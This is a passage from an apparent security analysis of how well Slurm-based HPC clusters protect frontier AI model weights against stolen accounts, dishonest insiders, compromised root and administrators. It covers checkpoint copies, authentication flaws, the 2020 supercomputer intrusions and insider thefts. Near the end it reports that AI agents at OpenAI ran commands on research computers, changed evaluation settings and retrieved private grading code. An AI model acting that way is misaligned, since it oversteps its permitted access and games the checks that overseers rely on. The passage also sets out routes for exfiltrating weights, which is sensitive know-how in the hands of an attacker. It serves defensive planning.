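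Where a scheduler places a job also affects how long the job's messages take. In Meta's network, Salpekar and colleagues report, messages between racks in the same zone of a building take 7 times as long as messages within a rack, those between zones 15 times as long, and those between buildings 30 times as long. Slurm can take the network into account when placing jobs, but this gives it no advantage over MAST, which Meta customised to do the same, as Meta's engineers explained in @Scale's *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024).

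Another reason is habit, since researchers who used a university cluster already know how to write a Slurm script. On Meta's research clusters, they submit such scripts themselves or use a small Python tool that does it for them. Kokolis and colleagues wanted to give users the GPUs they asked for with "no strings attached", without making them learn new hardware or virtual machines. They credit this mature, simple design with getting the clusters into service in only a year and a half. The Kubernetes route Lockwood describes has more parts. The researcher writes a program for Ray (a framework that coordinates work across machines), fills in a template and submits it, and two further programs then queue the job and assemble the machines.

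Lockwood nonetheless considers Kubernetes better for this kind of training, because a crashed node takes down the whole job on Slurm, whereas Ray can replace the failed worker and leave the rest running. Work at Meta by Salpekar and colleagues suggests that the scheduler is only part of the explanation. They attribute the need for a full restart to the training method and the communication software, which require a fixed set of GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, a restart took up to 10 minutes and a failure occurred every 18 minutes, so the cluster did useful work only 44 per cent of the time. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the GPUs into groups that could fail and recover separately. A developer could gain much of this benefit by changing its training software, whichever scheduler it uses.

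### NVIDIA's purchase of Slurm's developer

A developer that chooses Slurm also depends on SchedMD for new releases and expert support. In December 2025 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had bought SchedMD and promised to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral.

Five people in AI and supercomputing told Cherney and Nellis about fears that NVIDIA would subtly favour its own products, for instance by supporting its new chips before AMD's. Those in the AI industry pointed to Bright Computing, a maker of cluster software that NVIDIA bought in 2022. They said its software now performs worse on other companies' chips unless customers do extra work. NVIDIA denies this. Some users instead hoped that NVIDIA's money would bring long-awaited updates to Slurm.

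On 14 April 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the US secretaries of energy and defence about NVIDIA's purchase of SchedMD. She called Slurm a "chokepoint" that competing firms need to operate government supercomputers (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Los Alamos National Laboratory had planned to buy support for a future system directly from SchedMD, and an Air Force intelligence squadron had found that only SchedMD could provide the support it needed. Warren asked whether any contract obliges NVIDIA to keep Slurm open and whether the departments had alternatives, and she requested answers by 5 May.

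Warren overstates the effect of the purchase when she writes that it turns Slurm into a proprietary product. The existing code remains open-source, and anyone may copy and develop it. The dependence on SchedMD's staff is more serious, since few other people know the software as well. Warren was concerned about competition and government machines, not the theft of weights, and neither she nor the Reuters sources gave an example of NVIDIA making Slurm worse for anyone.

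Security fixes come mainly from one supplier, and a malicious change in that supplier's releases could reach many clusters. This was already true before the purchase, when SchedMD was independent. A frontier developer with weights to protect can afford to inspect the code and maintain its own version, which a physics department usually can't. Developers that use several kinds of chips have another reason for caution. Anthropic's *Software Engineer* notice, for example, lists Google's and Amazon's processors alongside GPUs.

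### Why engineers want to log in to the nodes

Researchers and engineers also want a shell on the compute nodes, a command line where they can inspect a running program and the machine it runs on. The usual justification is that hardware fails constantly in long runs. *MCCL* (2026) gives a simple estimate that the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably come within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. Meta's published figures, from Kokolis and colleagues, the Llama 3 paper, and Salpekar and colleagues, show the same pattern. The 2024 figures are out of date because the largest runs have since become several times larger.

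| Published | GPUs in the job | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (history) | 1,024, on Slurm | 7.9 hours |
| 2024 (history) | 16,000, for Llama 3 | About 3 hours |
| 2026 | 32,000 | About 2.6 hours |
| 2026 | 100,000 | 18 minutes |

The Llama 3 figure comes from 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The figure for 32,000 GPUs comes from Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and an assumption of eight GPUs per server.

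Most of these failures do not require anyone to log in. Meta's software detects and removes most faulty servers automatically. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Faults that don't stop the job are harder to find. A damaged component may keep working slowly, or a processor may produce wrong numbers without an error message. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, about one in 18. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

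In one of these cases, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers worked out which machine had held them and found the fault there. Meta later developed a test that repeats the same training on different machines and compares the resulting checkpoints. Both methods involve reading at least some of the weights. RAND's rule that even authorised staff should not be able to read weights freely is therefore difficult to apply, at least to the few engineers who investigate such faults.

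Protecting a training run against failures also creates more copies of the model. In Meta's new training method, each of 10 to 20 groups of GPUs holds a complete copy, and a group recovering from a failure fetches the current state from the memory of healthy machines. The job still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour.

Ordinary researchers want access because their own code fails. On Meta's larger research cluster, 24 per cent of jobs ended because the program reported an error, compared with 0.1 per cent that Slurm recorded as node failures. For Llama 4, Meta (2025) helped develop a shared file system specifically to allow interactive debugging. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit developer of open models, could not start debugging jobs quickly enough. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026,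 reports that some users kept GPUs occupied with jobs that did nothing, so that they could connect to them when a problem arose.

Researchers therefore do need shells, but they may not all need one on the nodes of a run that holds frontier weights. They could probably find many of their bugs with a small test model on a separate cluster. Someone would still have to log in to the real machines to diagnose faults that appear only at full scale.

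### Is a cluster with one employer safe enough?

A developer has an advantage over a university because all its users work for one employer, which can vet and dismiss them. A frontier training run may also occupy an entire cluster for weeks, leaving no other users on its nodes. But a single checkpoint may be worth more than everything else on the developer's cluster.

This comparison fits production clusters better than research clusters. Meta's larger Slurm cluster received about 7,200 jobs a day, and Kokolis and colleagues call both of their clusters "multi-tenant". The tenants were project groups inside Meta, each with its own GPU quota. But the mix of many small jobs and a few huge ones resembles that of a university cluster.

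Some developers also have outside customers. Mistral AI sells computing capacity, and the access roles that customers assign to their staff correspond to Slurm accounts. Mistral may well keep these customers separate from its own training runs, but a developer cannot assume that everyone with an account is a colleague.

If a cluster's users are all colleagues, rival organisations no longer share the machine, but a shared employer does not rule out compromised accounts, coerced administrators or misbehaving AI agents. Barriers between users could therefore do more than slow down people who want the same thing.

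Vetting makes each researcher less likely to be dishonest, but the developer needs every researcher to be honest, so a low risk per person can still be a substantial risk for the company. Nobody knows what share of vetted employees would be willing to steal the weights, but if it were one in a thousand, for example, a staff of 500 would have about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one such person.

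Ai2's experience also casts doubt on the idea that colleagues will reliably cooperate. Its roughly 150 researchers competed for GPUs under a system that let them set the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every job had high priority. Ai2's engineers described this as a tragedy of the commons and replaced the system with budgets of GPU time. The researchers meant no harm, and inflating a job's priority is very different from stealing a model. But haste led them to work around rules that depended on their restraint, and it could just as easily lead a researcher to copy a checkpoint into a badly protected directory.

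The argument is more convincing when every user of the cluster already has permission to read the weights. Barriers between those users would then do little to prevent theft, and the developer would do better to limit what can leave the cluster. A small team with its own cluster could be in this position, but a general research cluster probably isn't, because someone testing an idea on one GPU doesn't need the company's best model. Even a developer as small as Ai2 has three times as many staff as the 50 people RAND would give direct access at SL3.

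## What can a stolen account, a dishonest researcher or an administrator reach?

The answer depends on which copies of the weights exist, who may read each one, and which part of the cluster enforces those permissions. For example, a developer might train a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) on a conventionally configured Slurm cluster.

In this example, the run has its compute nodes to itself. Every login and compute node mounts the same Lustre file system and holds the same identity key. The run writes unencrypted checkpoints to a directory that the model's researchers, who form one Linux group, can read. Ordinary users don't have root. Lustre and Slurm otherwise keep their default settings, and staff can send large files out of the cluster for their work. Research centres typically work this way, but some developers, such as Anthropic, are stricter.

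### Two terabytes of weights in a 14-terabyte checkpoint

At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 TB. A checkpoint from which the run can resume is seven times as large, and *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The training program computes with 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each. It also keeps a 32-bit copy, which takes another four bytes per weight, because very small numbers would otherwise be lost to rounding. The optimiser, which decides how to adjust each weight, stores two running averages per weight at four bytes each. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the whole model.

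Other figures are close to this. The trillion-parameter model in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) had a checkpoint of 13.8 TB. Lockwood's *storage for LLM training* assumes 16 bytes per parameter, which would give 16 TB for a model of that size. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), an organisation that supports Lustre, list 18 TB for the "1T" model in a storage benchmark. The benchmark's three smaller models all take about 13 bytes per parameter, so the "1T" model probably has well over a trillion parameters.

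A thief who only wants to run the model needs just 2 TB of the 14 TB checkpoint. Neither size is much of an obstacle inside the cluster. The file system in the 2021 work delivered up to 1 TB per second, enough to supply a complete checkpoint in about 14 seconds. Size matters at the network edge, where a strict cap on outgoing data could make a theft take months or years.

### Where the copies sit

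During the run, the weights are in the memory of the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). If the developer spreads one copy of the model evenly over 64 nodes, each node holds about 31 GB of weights, which cannot work as a model without the other 63 parts.

Parts of checkpoints may also be in the nodes' ordinary memory or on their local disks, where a run can recover them quickly after a failure. In Han and colleagues' system, each node keeps recent checkpoint data in its own memory and sends a copy to a neighbouring node in the same rack. Complete checkpoints move to remote storage in the background. Han and colleagues tested the system on only 16 GPUs.

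Shared storage holds complete checkpoints, usually many of them, and a thief needs only one. Lockwood analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production training jobs, an average of about 2,100 per job. If the run in the example wrote that many and kept them all, they would fill about 30 petabytes, though a developer would probably delete most of them.

Other teams then use the checkpoints. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes this at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Evaluation jobs repeatedly load checkpoints on separate machines to measure the model's quality while training continues, and later stages of training start from them. Each GPU saves only its own slice of the model, so a job with a different number of GPUs has to divide the model up again. Over six months, ByteDance's platform had to do this 19,844 times for evaluation, 13,080 times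 for a new stage of training and 1,870 times to resume an interrupted run. This suggests that most of the demand for checkpoints comes from outside the run that wrote them, although the figures include image and video models as well as text models and leave out jobs that could use the slices as they were.

ByteDance's earlier method also created extra copies. A separate job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it for a particular number of GPUs and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. The new system rearranges the data as it loads, so those copies are no longer needed. But users still choose where to save their checkpoints, partly by personal preference. The options range from local disks for debugging to shared storage for formal training.

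Routine HPC storage policies have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues report that some sites automatically delete old files from the parallel file system, so users must move results elsewhere to keep them. Sites often don't back up user data and expect users to keep their own copies. A careful researcher would therefore duplicate an important checkpoint.

A thief may prefer an evaluation copy to the original, because the copy can leave out the optimiser's data and be ready to run. The copy may also be less well protected, and RAND notes that one less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

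### What each barrier controls

Six barriers could stand between a person and these copies:

- The scheduler decides who gets which machines, when and for how long.
- File permissions determine whether a file's owner, its group and everyone else may read it.
- Group membership determines which users have the group's rights.
- The node's operating system enforces file permissions and keeps users' programs out of one another's memory.
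- The storage server can refuse a node's requests or restrict which directories the node sees, if a site sets it up to do so.
- The network edge limits what can leave the cluster.

Slurm, the scheduler, checks a researcher's request for machines and allocates them, but it takes no part when her program opens a checkpoint. The node's operating system controls that access by comparing her user ID and groups with the file's permissions.

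The same division applies on commercial AI clusters. In *Managing file access in a Soperator cluster*, Nebius tells customers of its Slurm service to control access to training data and results through users and groups.

Scheduler settings therefore cannot stop a researcher who is entitled to read the weights from copying them. An administrator could bar her from the partition where the model trains, cut her GPU quota or put her jobs at the back of the queue. These limits would make it harder for her to run the model on the cluster, but copying a file takes no GPUs. She may not need to submit a job, because she can also reach the files from a login node.

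It is hard to let people compute with the weights on such a cluster without also letting them read the weights. For a researcher's own code to load a checkpoint for fine-tuning, her account needs permission to read it, and the operating system cannot determine whether her program will train the model or copy it. Letting her use the weights without being able to read them requires a program that runs under a different account, loads the weights for her and returns only results.

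The scheduler still matters to security because it can keep other people's jobs off the nodes that hold the weights in memory. An attacker who took control of it could also get around file permissions by running programs as someone who is allowed to read the checkpoints. However, protecting the scheduler well cannot make up for file permissions that are too broad.

### Which barriers stop whom?

The table shows what each actor would have to get past to reach each copy in the example. The stolen account belongs to someone outside the model's group, and the dishonest researcher is a member of that group. Root on one compute node has its own column because an attacker could gain it without being an administrator.

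| Copy | Stolen account outside the group | Dishonest researcher in the group | Root on one compute node | Cluster administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and node memory | Scheduler, if the site blocks sign-in to other people's nodes; node's operating system | The same, unless the run is her own | Nothing on this node, which holds only part of the model | Nothing |
| Local disks | The same, plus file permissions | Scheduler, on the same condition | Nothing on this node | Nothing |
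| Checkpoints on shared storage | Group membership and file permissions, which the node's operating system enforces | Nothing | Storage server, but only if the site has configured it | Nothing |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning directories | Whatever permissions the person who made the copy chose | Usually nothing | Storage server, on the same condition | Nothing |
| A copy outside the cluster | Network edge | Network edge | Network edge | Network edge, unless she controls it |

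An intruder who steals the account of a researcher in the group faces the same barriers as the dishonest researcher, because the cluster grants rights to accounts, whoever is using them. An AI agent can likewise reach whatever the account it runs under can reach.

An intruder outside the group can look for the least protected copy of the weights. The run's own directory may have correct permissions while a colleague's evaluation directory is open to everyone on the cluster. The intruder can also use the stolen account on many machines. In a mailing-list discussion about clusters where a user signed in to one machine is accepted by the others, Bisbal (2020), a software engineer at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, warned that an account compromised on one machine is compromised on all of them. An engineer from Los Alamos had recommended this arrangement in the same discussion because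 it spares users from managing their own sign-in keys. Bisbal preferred that users authenticate to each machine separately, which would limit the damage.

A dishonest researcher can read the checkpoints on shared storage, so the only remaining barrier is the network edge, which HPC sites often design to let large files through. According to Guo and colleagues, data transfer nodes often do not sit behind a conventional firewall, because inspecting all the traffic would slow it down. They are instead in a Science DMZ, a separate part of the network for large scientific transfers. A research centre has good reason to make exporting 2 TB easy, but for a developer of frontier models the same design weakens the last barrier against theft by its own staff.

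An administrator can read every copy in the example and may also be able to change the rules at the network edge. Real sites often divide these powers to some extent. Guo and colleagues write that fewer people often have access to the systems that configure all the other machines than to the rest of the management zone. The table's last column describes an administrator with full rights, and some administrators could probably do less.

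Encryption can keep some administrators from reading the weights. Lustre can encrypt files on the node before sending them to storage, so the storage servers never hold the key. The Lustre Wiki recommends this for data that must stay confidential even from storage administrators. Without the key, a person can still see a file's size and delete the file, but cannot open it. The nodes that train the model need the key, though, and Lustre's manual states that they keep decrypted data in memory while they work with a file. An administrator with root on those nodes could still read the weights. This encryption doesn't hinder the dishonest researcher either, because it is designed to be invisible to anyone with permission to use the file.

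### Why root on one node can matter everywhere

Root on a single node gives an attacker only that node's share of the model in memory, about 31 GB in the example. The rest of the danger comes from other machines accepting the node's credentials and relying on it to identify the user requesting a file.

For Slurm's built-in authentication, SchedMD requires an algorithm called HS256, which uses the same secret key to create credentials and to check them. Any node that can check credentials can therefore also create them, and an attacker who steals this shared key can claim to be any user on any machine. If each machine had its own private key, stealing one would let the attacker impersonate only that machine.

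Since version 24.05, Slurm's built-in authentication method has let a site hold several keys, each with an expiry date, and replace them without restarting the whole cluster at once. This shortens the time a stolen key is useful, but the key gives the same access while it is valid, and someone who still has root on the node could also read its replacement.

Storage adds the second problem, which also occurs outside Lustre and HPC. Many Linux machines reach shared files through NFS, an older and simpler network file system. Red Hat's *The AUTH_SYS authentication method* explains that under AUTH_SYS, the client machine sends the server the user's ID number and group number, and the server relies on them. Myklebust and Lever write in *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, an internet standard, that the method remains common despite its known dangers, partly because the established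 alternative is resource-intensive to run on many machines. Their standard lets a server check which machine is calling, but not which of that machine's users made the request.

Root squash, Lustre's best-known protection against root, has a similar gap. It makes the storage server treat root on a node as an unprivileged user. Without it, according to Lustre Wiki, root on any node can read, change or delete any file. Google Cloud's managed version of Lustre leaves it off by default. Even when it is on, according to Lustre's manual, it does not stop people from accessing other users' files. Root on a node can still act as an ordinary user on the file system, including one who is allowed to read the checkpoints.

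A site can close much of this gap at the storage server. Lustre can group nodes and limit which users the server recognises from each group. If the checkpoint's readers are not on the list for a general research node, the server will not let that node act as them. The server can also restrict a group of nodes to one directory of the file system. Lustre's manual describes this as a way to keep tenants apart even when they have root on their own nodes, so it is a real barrier against the threat in the third column of the table.

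This protection depends on the server correctly identifying each node. Lustre's default setting does not protect connections, so the site would have to secure the network physically or give the nodes cryptographic keys. The protection also works best when each node has a fixed purpose, but a batch scheduler may assign a node to a different project every few hours. Changes to Lustre's node groups take about ten seconds to spread, and the manual recommends making them during maintenance or while the affected nodes are not writing. A frontier training run that keeps the same nodes for weeks fits these limits much better than a research cluster that runs thousands of small jobs a day.

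Even then, the shared identity key remains a weakness. An attacker who holds it could impersonate a user allowed to read the checkpoint, on a node from which storage correctly accepts that user's requests. To limit the damage from one compromised node, a developer has to fix both the identity system and storage, because an attacker can bypass a fix to either one by exploiting the other.

### If only a few people may read the checkpoints

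Suppose the cluster has 500 accounts and 200 of them belong to the model's group. A randomly stolen account has a 40 per cent chance of giving access to the weights. If the developer cuts the group to ten people, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Attackers choose their targets, so the real benefit is smaller than this drop, but they would have only ten useful accounts to target, which the developer could watch more closely.

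In the table, 190 researchers move from the second column to the first. They must now get past group membership and file permissions to reach the checkpoints on shared storage. The ten who remain in the second column face no more barriers than before. Someone with root on a node has the same access as before unless the developer also restricts which nodes can reach the directory. That restriction is easier when few people and few machines need the directory.

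The row for evaluation and fine-tuning is the difficult one, because the other 190 people presumably had access for a reason. The figures from Wan and colleagues show how much of the work on a model depends on reading its checkpoints. If evaluation teams keep their own copies, restricting access to the smaller group protects only the original. RAND's SL2 benchmark already calls for keeping all copies in a limited number of controlled, monitored places, which RAND treats as a precondition for many other protections.

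Evaluation may be fairly easy to do without giving evaluators access to the weights, because most of them need only scores. An automated account could load each new checkpoint, run a fixed set of tests and publish the results. Fine-tuning with a researcher's own code and research that examines the weights themselves are harder to arrange this way. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about cutting the number of people with access to the low tens. RAND suggests that more restrictive interfaces to the weights can ease the conflict between security and use, since people can keep using a model they cannot copy.

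Making the Linux group smaller does not change what an administrator can reach, because Linux checks a list to decide who belongs to the group, and on a conventional cluster an administrator can edit that list without anyone else's involvement.

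## What have real intrusions and insider thefts shown?

In May 2020, intruders used legitimate researchers' accounts to move between supercomputing centres across Europe. Centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland closed their machines within days of one another. The centres' notices make it fairly clear how the intruders spread, but not what they wanted.

### How the 2020 intruders moved between centres

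The security team of EGI, a European federation of research data centres, warned that the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). SSH is the standard program for signing in to a remote Linux machine. A user can create a pair of keys, copy the public one to every machine she wants to reach, and keep the private one to herself, so that she doesn't have to type a password each time.

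Davenport (2026), a mathematician who led the University of Bath's response, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* why this arrangement suited the intruders. British researchers usually start on a university cluster and work up to regional and national ones, and heavy users hold accounts on as many machines as they can. SSH keeps a list of the systems each user has visited, and often a second file with the account names and keys for reaching them. An intruder who takes over one account can use these files to find other systems to enter. Users can also leave a private key without a passphrase, and the administrators of the machines it opens cannot tell whether it has one.

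Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users. On 12 May, university staff learned that an account involved in the attack had access to it. That evening the system administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root, but by the next afternoon the team believed that the intruders had compromised the cluster, and took it offline. Just before midnight, HPC staff elsewhere in Britain reported that their own intruder had gained root and left behind what was probably a toolkit for altering logs.

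Bath never found out how the intruders gained root access. Davenport thinks they used a flaw that nobody had yet published, in which case faster updates would not have helped. The university reopened Balena without knowing whether it had fixed the vulnerability, and Davenport notes that six years later the unclassified research community still doesn't know what the exploit was.

Four centres published enough to date their closures.

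| Centre | Machines | Closed to users |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | ARCHER, the British national supercomputer | 11 to 21 May |
| Bath | Balena | 13 to 22 May |
| Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich | Its high-performance computers, which kept running jobs | Mid-May until at least 1 June |
| Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) | ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0 | Mid-May to mid-June |

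The Edinburgh dates come from Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020), in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*, and the German ones from LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) and a notice by KIT (2020). Many more clusters closed, including three more in Baden-Württemberg and three at Jülich, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. The Swiss national centre, CSCS, told SecurityWeek that it was investigating "illegal access". HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) reports that the operators of Isambard, a regional machine in England, also took it offline but found no evidence that anyone had got in.

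Cleaning up was laborious because nobody knew which credentials the intruders held. Edinburgh reset every user's password and keys, changed the administrators' credentials and restored local file systems to their earlier state. Requests handled through ARCHER's self-service system rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, which Simpson and colleagues attribute to the reset. The German research centre HZDR deleted all SSH keys in its central systems, including those for its code-hosting service (*Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys*).

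Edinburgh discovered the intrusion with help from staff of Cray/HPE, the machine's manufacturer, who recognised a trace of an exploit because another site had warned them about it. According to Davenport's reconstruction, Jülich told Cray in Germany, which told Cray in Britain, which told Edinburgh. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said the first break-ins had occurred around the beginning of the year, so some intruders may have had access for months before anyone closed a machine. A frontier developer could not count on such a warning, because the organisations best placed to give it may be its competitors.

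### What did the intruders want?

The usual explanation for the attacks is cryptocurrency mining. EGI's team said the attackers were using processors to mine Monero. SecurityWeek adds that EGI described two incidents that might not be connected, so mining may not explain all the closures. EGI (2020) had found no evidence by 20 May that its own federation's data centres were affected.

Several victims rejected or doubted the explanation that the hackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency. The University of Edinburgh said that reports of mining on ARCHER were incorrect. Davenport and others suspected that the mining might be camouflage. Kranzlmüller considered the mining explanation unproven, but thought it even less likely that the hackers wanted coronavirus research.

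Kranzlmüller said that outsiders would struggle to use such specialised data and algorithms, and that scientists publish results of this kind anyway. Neither reason would deter a thief from taking secret weights. Bath had limited what it could lose, because Davenport's policy was to keep sensitive data off the cluster.

Nobody has shown that the intruders stole research data, but nobody has ruled it out. Edinburgh found no evidence that they had affected any research data. At Bath, Davenport told his university during the incident that there was no evidence either way. Kranzlmüller expected LRZ's monitoring to catch large amounts of data leaving at once, but a thief could avoid this by copying the data slowly. Bath believed that the attack on Balena began on 3 May, ten days before the closure. Copying the 2 TB of weights from the earlier example in ten days would require about 2.3 MB per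 second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

The episode is strong evidence that an intruder can gain root from a compromised account and use trust between sites to spread from one to many. It is weaker evidence about how an intruder would enter a developer's cluster. A company's researchers don't normally hold accounts at its rivals, so an intruder would have fewer chances to spread between companies this way, but could still move between one company's clusters if staff use the same keys on all of them.

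### The same pattern in 2004

*The Stakkato Intrusions* (2006), by Leif Nixon of Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, describes how an intruder known as Stakkato used stolen SSH passwords to break into hundreds of universities, companies and supercomputing sites between late 2003 and early 2005. Stakkato replaced the login software on compromised machines with versions that recorded passwords, including passwords for other machines. In spring 2004 the intrusions disrupted TeraGrid, a network that linked American research supercomputers.

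In 2009, US prosecutors charged a Swedish man, whom they identified as Stakkato, with breaking into NASA and the network equipment maker Cisco and taking Cisco's source code. If the charges were right, the person who exploited the openness of research clusters also stole a company's confidential software. Stealing source code resembles stealing model weights much more than cryptocurrency mining does.

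Operators responded unevenly. HPC-UK recorded that American HPC facilities widely required two-factor authentication by 2020, while staff at its meeting that May were still asking whether this would be overkill. Davenport judged that SSH suited a world in which the hostile people were outside, and the same applies to the wider trust model.

### Flaws that gave users other people's rights

The 2020 intruders needed an unknown flaw to become root. Researchers have since published several such flaws in the software that batch clusters depend on. The most serious recent one was in MUNGE, the service Slurm uses to identify which user sent a message.

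In *CVE-2026-25506*, published on 10 February 2026, Dunlap (2026) announced a flaw in MUNGE, the authentication service he maintains. A person with an ordinary account could obtain secret key material from the service and then impersonate any user to every program that relies on it. The flaw was in all versions from 0.5 to 0.5.17 and has a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 (high). Titouan Lazard, a security auditor at the French firm LEXFO, had reported it privately, and Dunlap released a fix with the announcement. He knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

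Slurm's lead developer, Tim Wickberg, who now works at NVIDIA, told sites to treat the flaw as if it let local users become root. Dunlap advised sites to schedule maintenance and replace their keys after installing the repair. But Wickberg recommended against replacing the key at sites that had installed the repair promptly, because it can't be replaced safely while the cluster is running. An operator that suspects theft therefore has to choose between interrupting everyone's work and continuing with a key that an intruder may hold. Both choices are bad during a run that handles model weights for weeks. Slurm's built-in authentication did not have this flaw, but a site can't safely switch to it while jobs are running.

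On 2 September 2026, Wickberg announced fixes for Slurm flaws with eight identifiers. One flaw let a user write files to places she had no permission to change, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* describes another, a memory error that an attacker could trigger in a Slurm process running as root.

The first of these, from September 2026, resembles an older flaw. In late 2023, SchedMD fixed a set of weaknesses, five of which Ryan Hall of Meta's internal attack-testing team had reported. One let an attacker alter the list of groups that Slurm consulted when copying files to compute nodes. The 2026 flaw involved the same list and the same copying command. Conventional clusters protect checkpoints through group membership, so a recurring weakness there matters more than the number of bugs. To Meta's credit, its staff were looking for such flaws, and a developer whose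 staff attack its own scheduler can find them before a thief does.

### How long do defenders have?

SchedMD tells paying customers about a flaw before everyone else. The gap was exactly two weeks for the September 2026 release. It was the same for a flaw Wickberg announced in October 2023, which could let a user take ownership of any file, and for one he announced in May 2025, which let a project coordinator promote users to administrator. A developer with a support contract can use the two weeks to repair its cluster, but the early notice also gives the details to many customers' staff, any of whom could misuse them.

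Sites that install Slurm from a Linux distribution may wait much longer for repairs. Debian repaired the September flaws in its current stable release on 7 September, five days after the announcement (*Accepted slurm-wlm 24.11.5-4+deb13u1*, 2026), but its tracker still lists the previous release as vulnerable. Ubuntu took about two and a half years to deliver some of the late-2023 repairs, which it released in May 2026 (*USN-8236-1*). An earlier flaw, from 2022, let an ordinary user impersonate Slurm's own account and possibly act as root. Ubuntu's repair is dated 30 October 2023 (*USN-6458-1*). Frontier developers can avoid these delays by building Slurm from source, if they watch for new releases.

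Users who can run any program can exploit flaws in Linux as well as in Slurm and MUNGE. In April 2026 Heidelberg University disabled every login node of its Helix cluster because of a serious Linux flaw, according to its *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability*. A developer, like a university, can shut its researchers out for a day or so, and could perhaps keep a large training run going while the login nodes are closed, as LRZ did with its jobs in 2020.

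AI-assisted bug finding has probably shortened the time defenders have to patch flaws, though the notices about Slurm and MUNGE don't measure by how much. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. Attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, or to study a published patch and work out what it fixes. They also had help from people, since a technical account of the MUNGE flaw was public within a week of the announcement, as James (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list.

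None of these notices credits an AI system with a discovery, and the ones that name a finder name a person. The batch of eight identifiers in September does not prove that discovery has accelerated, since SchedMD's release in late 2023 had six. The safer conclusion is that taking months to install a published repair, which was already risky when attackers needed skilled people to exploit the flaw, becomes riskier as models take over more of that work.

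### What insiders have taken from AI companies

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer did not depend on a security flaw. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, while working for Google, he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors said that he was meanwhile involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded.

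Ding had legitimate access to Google's network. According to the indictment, he copied text from internal documents into a note-taking program on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Google monitored data leaving the company, but his method avoided that monitoring. Google discovered the uploads only around the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after they began.

xAI made a similar accusation in August 2025, when it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models from his work laptop to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The allegations come from a civil complaint and are not court findings.

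Neither case involved the theft of weights. They show that vetted, well-paid staff sometimes steal and that a company may notice late, but documents are far easier to remove than a large model. Ding's files would probably have fitted within the quota of 1 GB per researcher per month that RAND suggests, whereas the 2 TB model in the earlier example is two thousand times the quota. His success is therefore evidence against relying on staff vetting or on software that looks for suspicious files, but it is little evidence against limiting outgoing data to protect weights.

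AI agents have also misused access inside a developer. OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, says that in July 2026 five of the company's agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

### No public theft through a scheduler

No one is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights through Slurm or another batch scheduler. The best-known leaks involved people or organisations that had received the weights legitimately, so better isolation of the training cluster would not have helped. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum within about a week of the company offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model.

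This absence is some evidence that no theft has occurred, since the sale or release of a stolen frontier model would be hard to miss. But a state that wanted the model for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might also not notice, because copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place and an intruder with root access can alter the logs.

Victims that do notice an intrusion may not tell the public. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public. Public institutions can also say little about an attack. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Beech-Brandt and colleagues, 2020) states that the analysis of the attack on ARCHER was complete, but does not state what caused the attack.

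There have also been few opportunities for such a theft, so a few years without a known case prove little. Only some frontier developers use Slurm, and those whose use is best documented have published the weights of many of their models. As a hypothetical example, suppose five clusters had each held secret frontier weights under a batch scheduler for three years, with a 5 per cent chance of theft per cluster per year. The chance of no theft at all would be about 46 per cent, and the chance of no known theft would be higher, because some thefts might never be discovered or disclosed.

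## How well can a hardened batch scheduler keep users apart?

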